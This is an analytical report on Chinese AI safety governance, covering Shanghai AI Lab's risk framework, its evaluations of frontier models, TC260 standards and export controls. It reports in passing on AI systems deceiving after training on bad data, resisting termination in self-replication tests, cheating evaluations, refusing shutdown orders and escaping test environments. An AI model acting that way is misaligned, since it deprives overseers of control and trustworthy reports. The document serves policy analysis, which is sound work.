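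China's AI researchers come from a small number of universities, so most executives will have some connection to most signatories. Yan Junjie of MiniMax, for example, took his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi works, but there is no reason to think that Zeng has ever influenced MiniMax. Because nearly every company has connections like this, they cannot explain why some companies are more careful than others.

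Even at Z.ai, where the tie is strongest, it is hard to tell whether Zhang Peng became more cautious by talking to Yao and Bengio or went to the Beijing meeting because he was already cautious. He would have signed the red lines and the Seoul commitments in either case. Z.ai's internal records could settle the question if they showed, for instance, that the company began testing for self-replication only after the meeting.

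The companies with weaker ties provide better evidence against the prediction. DeepSeek adopted its safety framework although none of its leaders is known to have signed a statement, so a company can adopt a framework without a tie to the signatories. ByteDance's signatures stopped after Beijing, which shows that a tie does not always keep a company involved.

The companies can also influence the scientists. Tang and Zhang Peng helped write calls for governments to regulate companies like theirs, and strict rules could cost them money. Tian Tian, who signed in Beijing and Shanghai, runs RealAI, which sells AI security products and would gain from a rule requiring more testing. There is no evidence that any of them changed the wording to suit their business. But the IDAIS meetings are closed, so outsiders cannot see which demands the participants dropped, or who objected to them.

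## Shanghai AI Lab as signatory and model developer

Shanghai AI Lab has no shareholders, unlike Z.ai, whose founders signed IDAIS statements as individuals but still have to satisfy theirs. The lab's researchers have signed two of the statements, and the lab co-hosted one of the meetings and trains its own large models. Putting an endorsement into practice should therefore be easier there than at any company. If the lab doesn't take precautions that its own staff recommend, there is little reason to expect more of Alibaba. Even if it does, Alibaba might not, because it has customers and investors to keep.

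### A state laboratory that trains models

The laboratory opened in Shanghai in 2020. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists it among the state-backed laboratories that founded the CnAISDA network. *AI Safety in China #17* reports that several Shanghai government bureaus worked with it to set up a separate laboratory for AI safety and governance in July 2024.

Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, worked for many years in IBM's research division, led AI work at the online retailer JD.com and founded a start-up before taking over the laboratory in 2024. He is also a professor at Tsinghua and chairs a group that drafts AI safety standards.

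Three of the laboratory's researchers, including Lu Chaochao, have signed IDAIS statements. Zhou signed none of the first four statements, though he served in a personal capacity on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

The laboratory releases its models under the name Intern, including InternLM, a series of language models, and InternVL, which also handles images. How they rank against Kimi or GLM in late 2026 is unclear, and the laboratory's own comparisons of frontier models leave them out.

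In July 2025, the laboratory described SafeWork-R1, a model it had trained to be safer. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) gives the model's starting point as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A second variant started from the laboratory's own InternVL3-78B, according to the model's download page. The use of Qwen is weak evidence that the laboratory did not have clearly better models of its own, since it would then have had less reason to choose a competitor's. The evidence is weak because developers often build on Qwen simply because it is familiar.

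### How the framework turns a risk into a decision

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework during the World AI Conference in July 2025, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported. A second version followed in July 2026. The framework has six stages, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, reduces it, and makes people inside the organisation responsible for the process.

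The framework sorts risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. A systemic risk comes from many systems or people acting together, for example when several AI agents cooperate in a fraud.

The laboratory's guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should improve as fast as capability. The name refers to the diagonal that balanced progress would follow on a graph of safety against capability. The law is a principle rather than a scientific law, since there are no agreed units for either axis.

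To judge a risk, a developer looks at three things together. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document from Concordia AI and Z.ai, define them as follows:

- The deployment environment covers where and how people use the model, including who the users are, which laws apply and who can supervise it.
- The threat source is whatever could set off the harm. It might be a criminal, a careless operator, a bias in the training data or the model's own misaligned behaviour.
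- The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. Analysts pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which largely determine whether the harm is possible at all.

A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, which the laboratory describes as a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome. The two lines divide models into three zones, each requiring a different decision. Many of these decisions assume that the developer keeps control of the model, so Tse and colleagues rewrote them for open weights.

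| Zone | Developer's decision under the laboratory's framework | Decision for open weights, per Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring | Publish the weights, provided that the risk stays acceptable even after someone has altered the model |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers first, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
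| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen | Suspend or postpone release; if the weights are already out, platforms and other developers have to respond |

The yellow zone changed the most. In the second version of the laboratory's framework, the developer can check users' identities, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers deploy it. These measures don't work on downloaded copies. Because the laboratory publishes model weights, this problem affects its own releases as well as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

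### One cyber risk, from scenario to release

Suppose an extortion gang wants to shut down a hospital's computers but lacks the skill to break in. The developer of a model that writes good code could set its red line at a model that lets such a gang disable a hospital on its own. It could set the yellow line earlier, at a model that can attack a realistic test network from start to finish without expert help.

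The gang is the threat source. The environment is the developer's own online service, where the developer can see what customers ask for. The bottleneck capability is persistence, because a real attack takes many steps and most of them fail on the first attempt.

The developer starts with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a computer and find hidden text. The model solves the easy ones, but when an attack fails, it repeats the mistake. It then fails every full attack on the test network. The developer puts it in the green zone and releases it.

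The next model recovers from its errors and completes several full attacks, so it has crossed the yellow line. The developer adds identity checks, trains the model to refuse attack requests and monitors accounts for misuse. It then retests the model with these safeguards on. If testers posing as the gang still succeed, the developer has to add more safeguards or treat the model as red and hold it back.

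If the developer wants to publish the weights, it can no longer count on the identity checks or the monitoring, and an attacker can train away the refusals. It must therefore test what the model can do after a capable team has altered it. Most gangs couldn't do that work themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Publishing the weights may therefore move a model into the yellow zone that would be in the green zone as a hosted service.

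Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration: how well society can withstand the attack. If hospitals have patched their systems and keep good backups, the same model does less damage. This is sensible, but it gives a developer more room to argue, because two honest teams could agree on every test score and still disagree about how well prepared the hospitals are. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each part, so there is no formula for settling such a dispute.

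### How closely it follows the scientists' red lines

Many of the framework's risk areas match the red lines the scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024. The laboratory's first technical report, published the same month as the framework, covers seven areas.

| Beijing red line | Nearest area in the laboratory's tests |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Self-replication; uncontrolled AI research and development |
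| Power seeking | No separate area |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical risks |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| Deception | Strategic deception and scheming |
| – | Persuasion and manipulation |
| – | Collusion between AI agents |

The yellow lines also resemble the "early-warning thresholds" of the Venice statement, which Lu Chaochao signed ten months before the framework appeared. Both technical reports that apply the framework list Lu as an author. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, signed the Shanghai statement in the same month that his organisation published the framework. The framework therefore matches the statements more closely in timing, content and people involved than anything from the companies discussed so far does.

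This is good evidence that the same people put the same ideas into both kinds of document, but weaker evidence that their thinking started with the statements. Lu may have signed in Venice because he was already working on thresholds, and American companies had published similar thresholds before either text appeared. The laboratory also used foreign tools. It ran Inspect, free software from the British government's AI Security Institute, to test how well models act as agents.

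### What the laboratory found in 2025

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen had open weights: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral. The other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The smallest open-weight models were a Qwen with 7 billion parameters and a Llama with 8 billion, and the largest were DeepSeek's, with 685 billion.

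The testers first measured general ability to see whether more capable models were also riskier. Scores varied widely. On GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI agents, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2, DeepSeek-R1 50.3 and the small Llama model 4.9. The testers then ran separate tests for each risk area.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they could shift people's opinions effectively. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were in the yellow zone.

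The biological and chemical results are the hardest to use. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said it needed to study the threats in more detail before it could claim more. The American developers who faced the same doubt in 2025 added safeguards before release. The models the laboratory tested were already public, so its finding led to no decision.

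Under the framework, a model's zone is supposed to determine whether its developer releases it. The laboratory assigned zones to other organisations' models after their release, when it could do no more than warn people. It did notice that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The laboratory tested whether several agents would work together to defraud people. It did not assign this kind of collusion to a risk zone because it regards collusion as a systemic risk, which cannot be judged from one model's abilities.

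### What changed in the 2026 version

In version 1.5 of the technical report, dated 15 February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models available by the end of January. They updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The lack of an update on biology is a real loss because the first version's findings were least certain there.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | New in February 2026 |
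|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green | 17 more complex scenarios, making 32 test environments |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Reasoning models clearly more persuasive than earlier ones |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Small amounts of bad training data led to wider dishonesty |
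| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenarios with limited resources and threats of termination |
| Collusion | No zone | No update |

In the cyber tests, models quickly solved exercises of low and medium difficulty but kept failing those that needed long planning. They were poor at correcting their own errors, so they often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all. Liu and colleagues also set AI attackers against AI defenders in repeated rounds, which helped the defenders repair more weaknesses.

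They found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its further training data was bad. This matters to companies that adapt open-weight models for their own use, since few of them inspect every training example. Reducing the share of bad data made the models slightly but measurably more honest.

Agents carried unsafe shortcuts from one task to the next and reused unsafe tools, and reminders to be careful gave only superficial protection. But the testers also watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and taking part did not seem to make them less safe.

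Liu and colleagues obtained their new persuasion results by having models persuade other models. One new training method cut the measured shift in opinion by up to 62.36 per cent without reducing the model's general capabilities. However, a model that can persuade another chatbot may be less successful with a person, and a defence that works between chatbots may not protect people.

A manager would find it much harder to tell from the second version whether to release a model. Its overview table marks which experiments are new or changed, instead of giving a zone for each experiment as the first version did. Its introduction also does not repeat the earlier conclusion that no model had crossed a red line.

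The second report covers China much better, however. The first included eight Chinese models from only two companies, while the second included eight from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. DeepSeek is no longer on the list of tested models, although the text introducing the list still mentions it. Together, the two reports covered every major developer compared at the start except Baidu.

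Liu and colleagues tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7. By December 2026 the two companies had moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4, which may no longer give up after a failed attack.

### The laboratory's own models

Neither list includes an Intern model. The omission is striking because the laboratory used those two reports to explain its lines, describe its tests and apply them to its competitors' models.

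Neither size nor lack of access can explain why the laboratory left its own Intern models untested. The first report included models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3 has 78 billion. The laboratory may have left them out because it wanted models from leading companies and thought readers would not trust its verdict on its own work. That concern would justify asking someone else to test the Intern models, but not leaving them untested.

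SafeWork-R1 came out about two weeks after the deadline for the first report, which did not include it. The second report also omits it, although SafeWork-R1 was more than six months old by then.

The laboratory has tried to make models safer. *SafeWork-R1* (Bao and 115 other authors, 2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which separate checking programs reward answers for meeting several standards, including safety. The paper reports that the model did 46.54 per cent better on average on safety benchmarks than the Alibaba model it was built on, without losing general ability. It also claims that the model was safer than leading closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

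So the laboratory put considerable effort into the research that its signatories wanted, but this is a different kind of evidence from a release decision. A safety benchmark typically shows how often a model gives a harmful answer, not whether an expert could extract dangerous knowledge from the published weights or how bad the result would have to be for the laboratory to withhold the model. The laboratory also measured its own success, and a model trained for safety should do well on safety tests.

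To show that it follows its own framework, the laboratory would need to publish which zone an Intern model falls into for each risk area, based on tests completed before release. If the model's weights are open, the tests should include a version retrained to remove the safeguards. A release delayed by a yellow result would be stronger evidence, but no such delay has come to light. The laboratory may have tested its models privately and had no reason to delay because all were clearly green, but outsiders can't distinguish that from not testing.

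The laboratory's research therefore clearly shows the signatories' influence, but its model releases show little sign of it. This is discouraging for what to expect from Chinese companies, which face more commercial pressure than the laboratory does. Publishing a risk assessment of an Intern model would take the laboratory a few weeks of work and perhaps cause it some embarrassment.

### Which companies have used the framework

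The laboratory chose models according to whether they were available, and it could download Kimi K2 or pay for access to GPT-5.2 without asking the developer's permission. Its results are therefore not evidence that Moonshot or OpenAI took part in the testing or accepted the framework.

Zhou's Tsinghua page lists the 2025 technical report by Chen, Lu and colleagues as adopted by international AI safety institutions, but doesn't name any. This is the kind of description academics write about their own publications. Even if it is accurate, adoption by safety institutions does not show that AI developers use the report.

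Z.ai is a much better case. In November 2026, three people from the company and five from Concordia AI wrote the companion framework for open-weight models (Tse et al.). It takes its red and yellow lines directly from the second version of Shanghai AI Lab's framework and keeps the same six stages. A Chinese frontier developer has therefore put its name to thresholds that a signatory's laboratory helped to write.

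Brian Tse of Concordia AI is listed first among the contributors. The list does not include Z.ai's two IDAIS signatories, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie, or anyone from Shanghai AI Lab, so Concordia AI seems to have brought the lab's ideas to Z.ai.

This evidence is limited for three reasons. The document makes recommendations to developers in general but does not commit Z.ai to applying the lines to its next model. Z.ai also had other reasons to write it, including new state guidance on open-source AI and the wish to reassure foreign customers. Finally, the company had already released a model in stages in August, three months before the document appeared. Tse and colleagues cite that release as an example of good practice, so they may have been describing what Z.ai already did.

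They also left loss of control out of their list of risks, which covers misuse and accidents, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk. The red lines they adopted still include loss of control. As a result, the company's document covers the scientists' concerns about criminals in much more detail than their concerns about AI systems escaping control. The choice is defensible, since a model that resists its developer may do so whether or not its weights are public. But an open model that behaves dangerously can't be withdrawn, which seems a strong reason to examine the risk before release.

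DeepSeek's framework, published a month later, also uses red lines, but it starts from a comparison with other models, while Shanghai AI Lab starts from threat scenarios. The term "red line" is now too common to show that DeepSeek copied it from the lab.

### A research exercise or a draft standard

Critics could reasonably describe the framework as research. The laboratory set the risk thresholds with Concordia AI, chose the tests, picked the models and judged the results. DeepSeek could keep a model online even if the laboratory placed it in the red zone, and nobody outside the laboratory would have to confirm a green rating for one of its own models.

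*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues generally for outside assessment. The field has few settled standards, so every framework will have gaps. An outside assessor can find them and give the developer a reason to fix them, while a laboratory reviewing its own framework has less incentive to look.

It is unclear whether the laboratory has a safety framework in the usual sense. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published policies in late 2025, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. It did not list Shanghai AI Lab, although the laboratory's framework had already been published. METR may have overlooked the framework, or it may have read it as advice to developers rather than as the laboratory's promise about its own models.

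Chinese companies' record is another reason for doubt. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of those that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and a template from a research laboratory puts companies under less pressure than a promise to governments does.

The best answer to the critics is that someone has to develop methods before regulators can use them. The laboratory, for example, helped draft a TC260 document on generative AI safety with the national computer emergency response centre and several universities. The document explains how companies should check their training data, their models' answers and the questions their models refuse. If such a document includes one of the laboratory's tests, companies that have never heard of the IDAIS meetings can end up using that test.

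The developers helped draft a later national standard. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and Ant among the drafters. It also lists a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, which may or may not be connected with the laboratory. Either way, a committee like this gives researchers regular contact with company engineers as they work on a text that the companies will have to use.

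Both documents predate TC260's September 2025 framework, so they are evidence that a route into state standards exists, but not that anything in the framework came through it. The Carnegie Endowment credits the framework partly to research laboratories. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote a commentary on it for the internet regulator's website. According to China Daily, he called it a "major leap" because its main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The regulator evidently trusted him to explain its policy, but he may have had no part in making it.

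Others could also adopt the methods without the zones. For example, a state testing centre could run the laboratory's 32 cyber environments on every new model without referring to a "yellow line". Concordia AI already monitors frontier models' risks on a public platform, the second version of which launched in July 2026.

A regulator would have to turn the lines themselves into pass marks before it could enforce them. Existing Chinese rules require a company to keep at least 2,000 test questions, which an inspector can count. Under the laboratory's framework, the inspector would have to decide whether a model makes an attack on a hospital realistic, which depends on the attackers, the hospital and the model. The company's engineers would usually know the model better than the inspector would.

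## From scientists to regulators

Regulators need experts to turn red lines into tests that AI systems must pass, and by 2026 some of the scientists involved in the international statements held posts where they could help. They reach the Chinese state mainly through CnAISDA, the network of Chinese AI safety institutions, and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. CnAISDA gives the best-known signatories a platform abroad. TC260 has more effect on companies because regulators use its documents.

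### CnAISDA and its leading figures

Concordia AI reported that leading Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA links existing institutions, according to Singer and colleagues, whereas Britain and the United States had created new government bodies for this work. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body that coordinates trade groups such as the semiconductor association. It may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent the interests of AI development.

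The network's leading figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. All three signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. CnAISDA therefore gives several signatories a semi-official role, although its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

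CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that its founders had designed it to test models at home, as the British and American institutes do. Some members run their own tests, but they began before joining. A network without a testing role can't give a company a bad result or delay a release, so any influence it has on developers has to go through officials.

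In June 2025 the same researchers concluded that CnAISDA had not yet turned its international work into substantive safety policy at home. Its activities since then are hard to trace, and no evidence has emerged that it has started testing models. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, soon predicted in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the World AI Cooperation Organization would take CnAISDA's place and become China's main international vehicle for AI safety. Twenty-nine countries signed up as founding members of the Shanghai-based organisation in July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

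If the new organisation replaces CnAISDA, diplomats may take over some of the work that gave the scientists their platform. The scientists have stayed active. Xue Lan and Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen took part in a safety forum with Yoshua Bengio during the World AI Conference that July. The subjects listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include open weights and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to make further improvements.

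### How advice becomes a standard

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It first publishes a framework, which sorts AI risks into types and suggests countermeasures. Next it plans the technical standards that would put the framework into practice, and invites research institutes and companies to help draft them. Regulators can then require companies to follow a finished standard.

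TC260 moved quickly from its first framework to standards. It published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a plan for standards four months later. According to Sheehan and Singer, the standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 of the framework came out, the committee asked organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The proposed grades depend on a system's level of intelligence, its purpose and how widely people use it.

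But China's first national AI security standards did not cover the risks that most concern the scientists. Version 1.0 of the framework mentioned AI escaping human control, while the standards dealt with current harms, as AI Safety in China reported in 2025. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published that September, also did not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. So a scientist can get an idea into a framework without any company having to test for it.

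### The AI Safety Working Group

TC260 announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing had handled most of its AI safety work. Zhou Bowen chairs the new group, and AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen, from the national computer emergency response centre
- Wei Kai, from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security
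- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

Wei Kai signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025. He is the clearest personal link between the statements and China's official standards, because he endorsed a call for rigorous tests and now helps run the group that could write them. Zhou did not sign any of the first four statements, but his laboratory's framework sets much the same red lines as they do. The other three vice-chairs come from security organisations and signed none of the four.

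This does not show that IDAIS influenced the state. Wei already worked for a ministry's research academy when he signed, so he may have brought official views to the scientists as much as he brought theirs to the state.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published six priorities for 2026:

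- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how well developed an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human personalities
- the safety of AI agents
- guardrails, the safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful results
- data security and personal information

None of these mentions biological weapons, deception or self-replication, but the work on agents and guardrails could cover some of those risks. A standard for guardrails might require a test of whether a model refuses to help someone make a pathogen, and one for agents might require a test of whether people can stop an agent that is doing damage.

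TC260's later research on agents was mostly about more immediate problems. In a 90-page report, the committee identified 11 threats and concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also proposed limits on agents' autonomy, which suggests some concern about human control, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

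Zhou has many other interests to satisfy. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's second full meeting in May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards.

### Three versions of the Governance Framework

TC260 has taken loss of control more seriously with each version of the framework. In 2024 it wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI system that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, version 2.0, in 2025, added that such a system might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Version 2.0 also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

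In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI models are beginning to optimise themselves and speed up their own progress, and that people need to watch whether this goes beyond what they can predict and control. According to OhmyNews, the new version also discusses cases in which models cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down.

The best-documented change on chemical and biological misuse came in version 2.0. In the first version, TC260 had already raised the possibility that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of weapons. In the second, it warned that terrorists might get this knowledge from models that retrieve outside information, and it advised developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their training data. OhmyNews describes version 3.0 as covering all the catastrophic risks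 in the American debate and many that American documents leave out.

Version 2.0 also contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The drafters warned that flaws in a published model can spread to every model built on it, and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The only remedy they proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which does little to stop criminals who have already downloaded the weights.

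Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the two bodies that led the drafting of version 3.0, said that China still lacked regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and guardrail strength. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted him three days after the release.

### Shared wording and shared drafters

Version 1.0 of the framework appeared six months after the IDAIS signatories published their red lines in Beijing. Both documents mention self-replication and power seeking, so the timing and content are consistent with influence. But foreign researchers and companies were already discussing both ideas. The framework also raises the possibility of AI becoming self-aware, which the Beijing red lines do not include, so it must have drawn on other sources as well.

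In another case, the state's advice came before the scientists' statement. In September 2025, TC260 recommended keeping weapons material out of training data. In April 2026, the IDAIS signatories used their London statement to ask open-weight developers to filter dangerous biology out of theirs. If a Chinese company starts filtering its data, the state's framework is at least as likely to be the reason as the scientists' request.

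Version 3.0 comes closer to the scientists' position on outside checks. The first IDAIS statement had asked for independent audits, and Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the other lead drafter, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Li did not say that the checks must happen before release or that a failed one would stop a model. Accounts of the three versions also don't mention the signatories' more distinctive demands, such as a safety case that convinces outside scientists or devoting a third of research spending to safety.

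The overlap between drafters and signatories is clearer among institutions than among individuals. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 include research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 brought together 26 organisations, according to OhmyNews. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists two bodies linked to the internet regulator first. None of the accounts of the drafting names an IDAIS signatory as an author. Even if a signatory's university or laboratory took part, that wouldn't show which of its staff did the drafting or whether they had read the statements.

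### What binds a developer

Chinese AI developers have many legal duties, but few of them concern the dangers described in the scientists' statements.

| Measure | Legal force | What developers must or should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Binding | File a model with the internet regulator before launching it to the public |
| Content rules | Binding | Prevent and test for prohibited content |
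| Labelling rules | Binding | Label AI-generated content |
| Rules on AI companions | Binding | Meet set requirements, including a ban on AI partners for minors |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Law, but with no new duties | – |
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Government policy | Improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents |
| Agent safety standard | In preparation; mandatory once in force | Not yet settled |
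| Governance Framework, all versions | Guidance | Manage a wide range of risks, including loss of control |

The binding domestic rules apply when a company offers a service to the public or produces certain kinds of content. None requires a company to stop because its model has become able to design a pathogen or deceive its engineers. The framework covers such abilities but imposes no duties.

Guidance can still affect a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 of the framework was not compulsory but that regulators could use it to judge companies. He also expected companies that followed it to gain customers' trust, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The prospect of being judged against the framework gives it some practical force, but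 companies have to guess which of its many recommendations an inspector will care about.

The agent policy is more specific. The internet regulator, the economic planning body and the industry ministry issued it in May. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported in September that China had begun drafting the mandatory agent standard, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the world's first.

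A general AI law might go further. In early 2026, two groups of Chinese legal scholars included extreme risks in their proposals. AI Safety in China reported that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted developers to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes that a loss of control might cause. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation, but the government has not committed to the scholars' text.

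Law scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models, which they would sort by capability and by how widely they could spread. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce some form of tiered governance for open weights. If it does, these scholars would deserve more credit for the idea than the IDAIS signatories, who asked for data filtering and delayed releases.

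### Xi's speech in July 2026

In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. According to The Straits Times, he told officials to pay close attention to the "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks of AI and said that it should "always remain under human control". Xi's statements carry far more weight with Chinese officials than those of any professor or standards committee.

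Xi's vocabulary is closer to TC260's than to that of the IDAIS signatories. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework covered inherent and application risks, and version 2.0 added derivative risks. The signatories speak of red lines, safety cases and early-warning thresholds. Xi's wording therefore most likely came from the regulator's own documents. The scientists may have influenced those documents earlier, but the speech provides no direct evidence that they did.

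The government was also interested in these risks before the first IDAIS statement came out on 31 October 2023. In an initiative earlier that month, the Foreign Ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The initiative is included in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official remarks compiled by MIRI, an American research institute.

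Incidents probably explain some of the greater urgency in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Wang's description fits these two incidents more closely than it fits any of the scientists' statements. Because the incidents are the kind of shock Haas described, it is hard to isolate the experts' contribution.

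### The draft export ban

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence, etnet reported. The proposed bans also cover agents designed for national defence and the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

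The commerce ministry's reasons for the controls resemble the scientists' concerns. A spokesperson said that non-state actors could use such tools against critical infrastructure and that the controls would keep AI under human control. In London that April, the IDAIS signatories had warned about criminals and other non-state groups acquiring advanced cyber capabilities. But the government had a more immediate reason from the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, who wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos threatened Chinese infrastructure.

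The draft comes closer than the domestic rules to a duty tied to what a model can do. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three thresholds:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have done so, and the largest used about a fifth as many.
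- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did by late October, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

Under the last threshold, a model could need a licence because it is unusually safe, so the draft is far from a safety rule. The other two thresholds use size and computing power, which are rough signs of capability but don't measure a model's knowledge of viruses or its tendency to deceive.

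The controls would also not restrict most ordinary releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies publishing open-source AI would get automatic licences. Customers abroad could keep using Chinese models over the internet, because the ministry does not regard this as an export of the model's technology. The controls, as the ministry describes them, would not stop a company from building an offensive tool for use inside China.

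Public consultation on the list ran until 15 November, but a temporary requirement to register exports of the 40 technologies took effect immediately, including for transfers already under way. Trade analysts saw the proposal mainly as part of the rivalry with Washington. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), the former American trade negotiator Wendy Cutler said the proposal would give Beijing more control over how much technology leaves the country and where it goes. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy, which supports her interpretation. The ban on malicious code is easier to explain as a security measure.

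### Have officials listened, or do they need representatives?

On one reading, Chinese officials have gradually accepted the scientists' concerns. TC260 has expanded its treatment of loss of control each year, a signatory helps lead its working group, and Xi has spoken about human control at the country's main AI event. The mandatory agent standard is the strongest evidence for this view, because a government that cared only about its image abroad would have little reason to impose new safety duties on its own companies.

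On a sceptical reading, the state uses well-known scientists to represent it abroad while putting growth first at home. This fits Singer and colleagues' view that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to join global discussions. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that academic debate seemed to have limited influence on policy. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies as an inherent safety risk of AI. Such controls are a legitimate worry for Chinese companies, but they have little to do with the risks that brought the scientists together.

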